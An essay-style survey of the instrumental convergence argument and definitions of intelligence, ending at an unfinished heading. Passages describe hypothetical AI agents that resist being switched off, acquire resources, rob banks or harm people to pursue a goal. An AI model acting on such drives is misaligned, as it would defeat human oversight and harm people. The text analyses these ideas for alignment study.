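# Intelligence as a general-purpose means: why ability helps with almost any goal, and whether that gives capable AI a reason to acquire resources

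## The argument and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final aims have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, becoming more capable and gathering resources. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated it since about 2008, mainly because of what it implies for artificial intelligence. If the claim is right, a capable AI system could end up competing with people for money, energy or computing power even if nobody gave it a goal that mentions them. Much of the case depends on intelligence being like money, in that both are useful for almost anything one might want.

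An agent, here, is anything that has goals and chooses its actions to serve them. Suppose that three agents have unrelated goals. One wants to cure a disease, another wants to win at chess, and the third wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island (an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will*, 2012). Better planning would help all of them. The first would waste fewer years on drugs that don't work, and the chess player would spot traps sooner. The sand counter would realise that the tide moves the sand faster than anyone can count it, and would weigh samples instead. More money would help all of them too. Laboratories and surveying equipment are expensive, and even a chess robot could spend it on chess books and tutors, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro pointed out in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013).

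### Goals and means

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps to achieve something else. AISafety.info's introductory article *What is instrumental convergence?* gives the example of someone who donates to a charity because they want poor people to live better. The better lives are the final goal, and the giving is instrumental, since the donor would stop if they learned that the money did no good.

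Instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this with a coffee-fetching robot in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The robot gets out of the way of a truck because it couldn't deliver the coffee if it were crushed, and it does this without any fear of death. If destroying itself were the best way to deliver the coffee, it would do so more readily than a person would.

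People often want something both for itself and as a means to other things. Most value staying alive for its own sake as well as for what they can do with the time. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes a similar point about curiosity: evolution gave people a taste for finding things out, whereas an imaginary AI system that wanted only paperclips would work out how many extra paperclips a given fact was likely to bring.

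A general-purpose means, such as money or energy, helps with a wide range of goals. A special-purpose means helps with few; a book of chess openings is no use to the sand counter. Whether a means is general-purpose can depend on how specifically it is described. "Acquire resources" is a good strategy for a great many goals, but "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" probably is not, since some other method will nearly always be better. Arbital also warns that something can help with a goal and still be a poor choice. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco would get a traveller there, but so would a $400 one. Showing that an agent has reason to choose something therefore requires comparing it with the agent's other options, not just with doing nothing.

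A resource is something that can be used for several goals but, once spent on one, is not available for another. Money and an hour of computer time are examples. Intelligence, or ability, here means what Bostrom calls "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", whatever the ends are. It is a general-purpose means but not quite a resource in the same sense, because using it does not use it up. A chess player who uses this skill in the opening still has it in the endgame.

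Goals also differ in whether they can be fully achieved. A capped goal, such as winning tomorrow's match or curing one disease, can be met in full, after which more achievement adds nothing. With an open-ended goal, more is always better. Omohundro's chess robot has an open-ended goal because it wants to win as many games as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, compare oxygen with wealth. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air do not keep stockpiling canisters of it. Most people would, however, take an easy chance to become much richer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent with many capped goals and a single open-ended one is open-ended overall, since it could always use more resources for something. That seems right, but it does not settle how the open-ended goal fares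 when it conflicts with the others. An agent that also cared about not hurting people might leave much of its open-ended goal unpursued.

### The expected-utility maximiser

Much of the literature works with an idealised agent, the expected-utility maximiser, which picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value by its own goals. A utility function *u* gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. For each option *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the option, and adds up the results:

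EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

Say that a chess agent gives utility 1 to winning tomorrow's match and 0 to any other outcome. If it plays without preparing, it wins with probability 0.5. If it first studies its opponent's old games, it wins with probability 0.6. If somebody switches it off tonight, it cannot win. The expected utilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0, so the agent studies and has a reason to avoid being switched off, although its utility function gives no value to studying or staying on in themselves.

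The philosopher Christian Tarsney stresses in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that this is an assumption about how an agent chooses means. It leaves the agent's goals open, because any ranking of outcomes will fit it, but it is still a substantial assumption. One defence is that agents who depart from it lose out. In a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards. Competitors would learn to exploit such preferences, and a system able to modify itself would have reason to remove them. Tarsney doubts that arguments of this type succeed. One reason for doubt, which Bostrom gives, is that an agent may lose very little by being somewhat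 incoherent if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker or if it refuses all bets. The model is probably best treated as a simplification that makes the reasoning easy to follow.

An agent that maximises expected utility may keep acting after it has reached a capped goal. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has made them and is 99.9 per cent sure that it counted correctly and that they all meet the specification. One more inspection would raise this to 99.99 per cent, a gain in expected utility of 0.0009. If inspecting uses up nothing the agent cares about, it keeps inspecting, and it has a reason to acquire equipment for more inspections. If each inspection carried a penalty of even 0.001, the agent would stop. So a cap on a goal does not guarantee modest behaviour from a maximiser, though a cap together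 with a small penalty may well produce it.

### Five premises

With these terms, the argument from the usefulness of intelligence to the danger of AI runs as follows.

1. One ability, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, serves many different goals.
2. More of this ability lowers the cost of achieving almost any goal.
3. Agents with almost any final goal therefore have reason to want more of it, as people have reason to want money.
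4. Greater ability also gives agents reason to acquire more resources.
5. Capable AI systems will act on these reasons, to a degree that harms people.

The first two premises are about ability and what it does. The third follows from them only if the agent can see the connection and the benefits of becoming more able are at least as great as the drawbacks. The claim about resources is separate, since an agent might want to be more intelligent and have no use for more matter or money. The last premise is a prediction about machines that people build, so reasoning about goals in general cannot establish it.

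Parts of this argument are old. In Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", and counted prudence and eloquence as power, along with riches and friends. He also considered riches a means of getting more power. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, applied a similar idea to machines. According to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), he speculated that an AI system trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproven statement about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build computers for the task.

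Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, was the first general statement of the argument as applied to AI systems. It covers "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" and argues that pursuing goals gives them tendencies to improve themselves, to protect themselves and their utility functions, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom, who credits Omohundro with pioneering the topic, thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge, and people can have reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without having an urge to do it.

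### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's 2012 paper contains the two statements that most later writers start from. One is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at every point. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which agents are possible, so some combinations could still be far harder to build than others.

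Intelligence, in this usage, is narrower than rationality or wisdom. Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher, imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that the man could still be superb at planning.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, improving technology and acquiring resources.

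Orthogonality means that people can't assume a very intelligent machine would be benevolent, or at least uninterested in possessions, just because it is intelligent. But orthogonality alone gives them little idea of what such a machine would do. Convergence lets them make a prediction without knowing the machine's final goal. Bostrom sees two other ways to make predictions, which are to trust that the designers gave the system the goal they intended, or to copy a human brain and expect human motives. When neither is available, predictions have to rely on convergent reasons. The concern about machines acquiring resources depends on both claims, because a machine would seek resources for kind ends if great intelligence brought kindness with it, and people could safely leave the sand-counting machine alone if convergence were false.

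*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis, arguing that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. On this view, intelligence comes with values built in, and stories about machines turning the planet into paperclips are highly unrealistic. This is plausible for animals, and Bostrom had similarly said that an intelligent alien that evolved would probably care about food, injury and offspring. But his thesis is about artificial minds, which need not have evolved. An argument from evolution would have to show that the link between intelligence and particular values also holds in systems that engineers train. The argument about AI risk does not require the full thesis. In Tarsney's reconstruction, it relies on the weaker claim that training a system to be very capable does not guarantee any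 particular final goal, such as human welfare or a dislike of power. It also relies on the premise that instilling the right goals is hard, or at least that it is hard to be confident of having done so before the system is in use.

### Accepting part of the argument

A reader can grant that intelligence is useful for almost everything, and that almost any agent has reason to want more of it, without accepting that capable AI has a reason to acquire resources.

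The premise about resources can be questioned, because ability can replace resources as well as create uses for them. A better chess program may find the same move with a tenth of the computation. An agent counting grains of sand needs only a bucket and a scale if it understands sampling, but would need many assistants if it didn't. If its goal is capped, an agent might want fewer resources as it becomes more able. Bostrom and Omohundro both expect advanced systems to want more, because extra matter and energy would be easy for them to get and nearly always of some use.

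The other place is the step from having a reason to acting on it at other people's expense. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that writers tend to conflate. The weakest is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money helps with many of Thorstad's own goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

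Omohundro also used bank robbery as an example, but drew the opposite conclusion. His chess robot would break into computers and rob banks because its utility function values only chess. The two disagree less than it seems, since the robot is defined to lack Thorstad's scruples, and Omohundro's own remedy was to build AI systems with cooperative goals and surround them with laws and enforcement. Their real disagreement is about whether actual systems will resemble the robot. Thorstad quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives tumours to every living person so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused on the ground that the aim was to reduce suffering. This is some evidence that a language model interprets instructions less crudely than Russell's system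 does. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do over weeks of unsupervised work, because a model can state the right reason in a conversation without giving anything up.

Defenders of convergence do not always assert the final premise either. Arbital describes the thesis as a fact about the range of possible agents, not a forecast of what any laboratory will build; developers might try to make systems that do not gather resources, and might succeed. Tarsney aims to partly vindicate the claim that power is useful for most final goals, but is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument, because it is not yet clear how hard it will be to train away the unwanted tendencies.

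## Defining intelligence so that wealth does not count as intelligence

The premise that more ability makes almost any goal easier to achieve depends on how "ability" is defined. If the definition counts wealth as intelligence, then comparing intelligence with money partly compares money with itself. If intelligence means success, the premise is true by definition, and no evidence could count for or against it.

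### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) summarized what experts' definitions of human intelligence have in common as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a formula meant to apply to machines, animals and people.

In their set-up, an agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the cycle repeats. They use rewards instead of instructions because many agents can't understand instructions, which is also why people train dogs with treats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps the dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will notice, change its guess and win more often than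 an agent that can't learn.

The formula adds up an agent's performance over all environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

*π* is the agent and *μ* is one environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and that gives a total reward of at most 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

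Legg and Hutter must weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them. They give simpler environments more weight because an intelligent reasoner also prefers simpler explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

A miniature version with three environments and invented numbers shows how the sum behaves.

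| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Generalist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple game | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Harder game | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores about 0.001 and the generalist about 0.091, even though the specialist plays perfect chess and the generalist plays it badly. For the same reason, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and picks a random action a tenth of the time. AIXI, an ideal agent designed by Hutter, ranks highest. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simple ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

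No computer could run AIXI or calculate *K* exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but cannot be administered as a test. *K* also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments, so changing the language can change how two agents rank. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but admit that they have no elegant solution. The no-free-lunch theorems do not apply to the measure, because they concern averages that treat all environments alike, and the measure weights environments unequally.

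### A gift of ten billion dollars

In *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. The money would let him achieve many more goals in many more environments, but he doubts anyone would call him more intelligent. The economist Robin Hanson had made much the same point in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, writing that wealth and power also let people achieve things that were unlikely beforehand.

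This is a good objection to Legg and Hutter's phrase, but it is much weaker against their formula, in which an agent is just a rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far. Muehlhauser's bank account is part of the environment, because it affects what happens after he places an order. The gift therefore puts him in a different environment without changing the rule. His score stays the same because the formula adds up performance over the same set of environments for every agent.

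Wealth is harder to separate from intelligence when a person spends money on a machine that does his thinking for him, because it is unclear whether the agent has changed or its environment has. For a person, the skull is a convenient boundary between the two, but an AI system that can rent more processors has no equally obvious boundary.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser repaired the phrase differently, by including resources in the definition. They define intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", a definition that Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also used in their joint work on the future of AI. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains each word in turn. Optimisation is steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as Deep Blue steers a chessboard towards winning positions. "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which can only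 play chess. It also excludes bees, which can't build dams, and beavers, which can't build hives, whereas a human engineer can look at both structures and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" separates the engineer from natural selection, which has produced eyes and wings but needed vast numbers of trials.

Muehlhauser defines efficiency as optimisation power divided by the resources used, and MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) adopts this ratio as a working definition of intelligence, which it describes as still imprecise. By this definition, if two agents are equally good at getting what they want but one needs far more resources, the one that needs fewer is optimising more intelligently. Ten billion dollars would help Muehlhauser achieve more, but spending it would also increase the denominator.

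### Optimisation in bits

To use the ratio, one needs a number for how much an agent has achieved. Yudkowsky's proposal in *Measuring Optimization Power* is to ask how rare it would be to do as well by chance. Take all the possible outcomes, count those that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got, and compare:

bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

An outcome as good as the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Each additional bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the raw odds soon involve numbers too large to work with. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

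The calculation requires knowing what the agent wants and what would have happened without it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later comparison of such proposals, assumes a default distribution over outcomes, which might describe what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The choice of default affects how much credit the agent gets. For example, a doctor whose patient would have recovered anyway has contributed few bits, if any, even though the outcome is good.

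Suppose a cable has 1,024 segments, one of which is broken, and each electrical test costs a dollar. Ana has $10. She tests from one end to the middle to learn which half contains the break, then keeps halving the remaining section until she finds the broken segment after ten tests. Ben has $1,024 and tests the segments one by one, which takes about 512 tests on average. Both have picked out one segment in 1,024, so both have achieved 10 bits, but Ana achieved 1 bit per dollar and Ben about 0.02.

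The difference between skill and wealth is clearest if Ana and Ben swap budgets. Ana still finds the break for $10 and has over a thousand dollars left. Ben can afford only ten tests and has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. With their original budgets, both repaired their cables, so no one could tell from the repairs alone who was clever and who was rich.

Bits measure how small a target is, not how much thought it takes to hit it. A commenter called Toby illustrated this by comparing two programs. One must output ten million identical binary digits, and the other must output ten million digits that form a pleasant song. Only two strings meet the first requirement, so meeting it counts for 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings are pleasant songs, so writing one counts for fewer bits, although it is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the uniform string looks easy only because people immediately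 see a short program that produces it. It would be harder to find than a song for someone who tried strings at random and was told only whether each was right or wrong. This reply is consistent, but it also means that a high number of bits is not by itself a sign of great intelligence.

### What is wrong with dividing by resources

Hanson objected to the ratio too. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes him as writing that "simply 'dividing by the resources used' makes little sense". Hanson wanted a production function, which economists use to describe how output on a particular task depends on several inputs. It shows how much the output rises when one input increases and the others stay fixed. In the cable example, the inputs are skill and money. With skill fixed, an extra dollar gets Ana a tenth of the way through another cable and Ben about one five-hundredth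 of the way. With money fixed at $10, replacing Ben's skill with Ana's raises the chance of success from 1 per cent to 100 per cent.

Hanson seems right about the ratio. On a cable with only two segments, Ben needs one test, just as Ana does, so each achieves 1 bit for $1. Ben's method is no smarter than before, but his ratio has risen fiftyfold because the problem is smaller. A ratio that changes so much with the size of the task can't be a fixed property of Ben.

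In a similar example from Yudkowsky, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to operations, but he suspects that the second mind has the better design. He has good reason to, because an agent guessing at random would need about a trillion times as many guesses to achieve 80 bits as to achieve 40, and the second mind used only twice the computation.

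The ratio gives an odd result even in the case that prompted it. Muehlhauser would presumably spend his first million dollars on whatever he could do most cheaply and his last billion on things that were harder to buy. His achievements would then grow more slowly than his spending, so on a literal reading the gift would make him less intelligent.

A poor ratio may also reflect an agent's preferences. If Ben is very rich and hates planning, spending $512 to avoid thinking about cables could be sensible by his own standards. Yudkowsky makes a related point about computers. Suppose a mind would rather have one more unit of memory than one more unit of processing power. An observer can't tell from this whether memory is really more useful or the mind uses its processors badly.

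He used examples like this to argue that production functions do not solve the problem either. They work best for interchangeable goods, such as tonnes of steel, while much of what minds produce is information, and two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Market prices allow economists to compare unlike things, but those prices depend on the judgement of other minds. He also pointed out that Hanson's method, like his own, involves division, because it divides extra output by extra input. But he conceded that his own version was "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources, and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering.

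In a partial ordering, some pairs have no ranking. One agent ranks above another if it does at least as well with the same resources, whatever the amount, and better for some amounts. Ana ranks above Ben in this sense. Cal doesn't know about halving but can build a $200 scanner that finds any break for a dollar. With $150, Ana can find the breaks in 15 cables, and Cal can't find any. With $300, Ana can find the breaks in 30 and Cal in 100. Neither ranks above the other, and it isn't clear that anything is missing from the description of their abilities. Yudkowsky still thinks clear cases exist. He expects that human engineers would do far better than natural selection given the same 3.85 billion years and number of experiments.

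Legg and Hutter had already rejected adding efficiency to the definition of intelligence, calling the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If they are not, it would be strange to deny that an immensely capable machine is intelligent because it runs on immensely powerful hardware. They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. Its brain would be much smaller, but nobody would call it more intelligent than a person for that reason. They even accept that a huge table of ready-made answers would be intelligent if it performed well enough.

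The rat is a convincing case, but it concerns resources inside the agent, while the ten-billion-dollar objection concerns resources outside it. Comparing agents in the same circumstances deals with that objection. Swapping Ana's and Ben's budgets does this, and Legg and Hutter's formula does it for all environments at once. The two definitions still disagree about hardware. If an AI system doubles its processors and can then solve somewhat harder problems, Legg and Hutter would call it more intelligent, but it might have become less intelligent on the ratio definition.

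Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that if a machine can build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy, it makes little difference whether anyone calls the machine intelligent. He added that he had invented his definition of intelligence for other work, and that the size of a target in a space of possibilities corresponds poorly to anything in the historical record. Ignoring the label is reasonable when the concern is danger, since people would have cause to worry about a dull but extremely rich machine too. But to decide whether intelligence gives an agent a reason to become rich, we have to define intelligence and wealth separately.

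### When usefulness is true by definition

Even when wealth is excluded, defining intelligence by success causes a problem for the second premise. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then the claim that more intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals is true by definition. We can't infer from it whether a system that does well on reasoning tests will be good at achieving goals.

Legg and Hutter's formula makes part of the premise true in this empty way. An agent with a higher score must collect more reward on the weighted average, but it need not do better at almost every goal. Suppose the generalist in the table changes its methods, and its expected rewards go from 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.8, 0.1 and 0. Its score rises from about 0.091 to about 0.103, although it now does worse in two of the three environments. So even on this definition, it is a further claim that intelligence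 helps with *almost any* goal, and that claim needs evidence.

The formula also does not equate intelligence with success on a particular occasion. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who answers yes gets the note, so a sensible player soon says yes every time. The player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because intelligence is about choosing what is likely to work given what one knows.

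Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six definitions and finds a related fault in those based only on results. Chen argues that successful adaptation is "more the result of intelligence than its definition". Tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, and some viruses can infect several species, but few people would call either very intelligent. It is also hard to tell from results how an agent got them. In the marshmallow experiment, children who put off taking a treat received more treats later. A child who ended up with more may have foreseen this, or may have wanted the marshmallow at once and waited only by accident.

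Chen's own definition of intelligence combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from one's predictions. Including prediction is an improvement, since anyone can compare a forecast with events without knowing what the forecaster wants. But including benefit makes the measure depend partly on success again, and therefore possibly on wealth. If two people are equally sure that a share price will rise, the one with more money to invest will benefit more. Chen's definition, like the others, should therefore be used to compare agents with equal means.

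Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which avoids most of these difficulties. Receiving money doesn't change this skill. An examiner could assess it by scoring forecasts, or by asking several people to plan the same project on the same budget. The definition isn't wholly independent of success, because a good plan is, roughly, one that is likely to work. But the ability to pick the best available option helps only if some options are better than others. The benefit of skill on a given task is the value of what a skilled agent would choose minus the value of what a less skilled agent would choose, and the definition doesn't guarantee that this difference is large.

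Sometimes intelligence does not help at all. Legg and Hutter describe an environment full of intricate relationships that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so a genius would do no better there than an agent that did nothing. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay ranked games by how much intelligence can influence the result, from fair roulette (not at all) through blackjack (a little) to chess and Go. On Bostrom's definition, the second premise means that most of what agents want is more like chess than roulette. This is probably true of curing diseases and counting sand, but it could have been false.

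Bostrom does not always keep to this narrow meaning. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for using three conceptions of intelligence. Sometimes it means the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do, and sometimes it means a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness. The third meaning, skill at prediction and planning, appears only later in the book. Moving between these meanings can hide a mistake in an argument. For example, someone might show that good planning is useful for most goals and then write as if intelligence were one quantity, the same in a chess program and a diplomat, that a machine could have more of. But prediction and planning might be a collection of separate skills that happen to go together in people.

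## Whether one ability serves many different goals

If prediction and planning are many separate skills, the premise that one ability serves many goals needs restating. A more radical objection is that every method of solving problems is as good as every other, which mathematicians have in one sense proved, and so no general skill at solving problems could exist.

### Every possible problem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published a proof that all methods of searching for good solutions perform equally well on average across all possible problems. This result and others like it are called no-free-lunch theorems. A game with three boxes shows why they hold.

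Boxes A, B and C stand in a row. Each either contains a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A player opens two boxes, one after the other, and keeps any coins. Dina and Emil both open A first. Dina expects neighbouring boxes to be alike, so she opens B next if A had a coin and C if it didn't. Emil expects coins and empty boxes to alternate, so he opens C next if A had a coin and B if it didn't.

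| Boxes with coins | Dina's coins | Emil's coins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Both average one coin per game, and so would a player who opened boxes at random. Dina learns nothing about the other boxes by opening A, because B and C each have a coin in two of the four arrangements with a coin in A and in two of the four without.

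Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of searching for the lowest point in a landscape. Averaged over all conceivable landscapes, walking uphill works as well as the usual method of walking downhill. In most of those landscapes, the height at one spot is unrelated to the height next to it.

The usual reply is that real problems have structure. Suppose that coins and empty boxes never alternate, which rules out a coin in only B and coins in only A and C. Over the six remaining arrangements, Dina averages 1.17 coins, a random player 1 and Emil 0.83. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that when all the problems in a set are equally likely, players tie if and only if shuffling the contents of any problem always produces a problem in the set. The six arrangements fail this test, because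 swapping B and C turns coins in A and B into coins in A and C. Igel and Toussaint think that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to pass it either. A map of the Alps, cut into small squares and rearranged at random, would no longer look like a mountain range.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add that real problems disproportionately produce data with short descriptions, a form of simplicity that Legg and Hutter's measure also favours. They found that neural networks designed for images could compress data from seemingly unrelated fields, and that language models tend to generate simple sequences even before training. A bias towards simplicity could therefore help a single learner in many fields.

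Wolpert thinks that a person who points to structure must also show that it favours their own method. In a world where coins always alternated, for example, Emil would do better than Dina. He argues that even the scientific habit of preferring theories that predict new data rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down. He is right that this is an assumption, but almost everyone makes it. Someone who rejected it would have no reason to prefer an engineer's bridge to one designed by throwing dice, so the theorems are no special problem for claims about AI.

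They do restrict "almost any goal" to almost any goal that an agent pursues in a world with regularities. The goal can be as odd as counting the sand on Boracay, as long as reaching it depends on things an agent can learn about, such as tides. The goal need not even have a pattern. If a safe's combination is random, no method of guessing it is better than any other, but a clever burglar might look for the paper where the owner wrote it down.

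### Acquiring skills and buying them

AI researcher François Chollet made this dependence on a range of problems part of his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. Calling a system intelligent is therefore incomplete without saying over what range of tasks.

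Skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in this sense, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet's extreme case is a table of stored situations and responses, which handles a new situation by copying the response from the nearest match. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, yet it would learn nothing that helped elsewhere. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, would judge such a table only by its results.

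Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. If researchers tested people on sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, the results would probably correlate, and one could speak of general fitness. But that wouldn't mean a very fit person could cope with any physical task, such as surviving on the surface of Venus. People's mental abilities have similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few dots on a page, which resembles everyday navigation. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than if they followed the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining dot.

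The comparison supports the premise about as much as it limits it. Human bodies evolved for a small set of activities but can climb Everest, and Chollet thinks human minds show the same surprising range. An agent on Earth with an unusual goal only needs to be able to learn the skills that goal requires, and Chollet's definition measures this ability to learn.

In 2019 he concluded that deep-learning systems generalised only to cases close to their training data. Single models now write software, solve research-level mathematics problems and complete some paid freelance work, which is far more than OpenAI Five could do. But they have also had far more training data, so their breadth alone does not show how efficiently they learn, though that may not matter to someone who wants the software written.

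### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two well-known AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. As evidence, he said they are terrible at chess compared with computers.

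Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. But he argued that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, because it approximates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess and the Boeing 747.

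LeCun and three co-authors defended his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if brains were approximate Turing machines, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible functions. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

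Neither side's argument about computation settles much. There are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 functions that give a yes or no for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts. Nearly all of them are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn, so failing to learn them is hardly a limitation. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines, by contrast, relies on too weak a kind of generality. A patient clerk with unlimited paper could carry out any computation by following written instructions, but that would not make him clever. This kind of generality gives no reason to expect that a more intelligent agent will reach more of its goals.

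Chess and the 747 are better evidence, and both support Hassabis. People are bad at chess, yet Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays better than Carlsen. Someone who only wanted to win games, and was free to use a computer, could have the program play them, so general ability would serve the goal by producing a specialist tool.

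Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to prevail, because a system that spreads fixed capacity over many tasks has less for each. But they recommend AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and that can also do things people can't. They therefore reject the word "general" while accepting almost as much breadth as the premise requires. LeCun describes intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

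### What mental tests have in common

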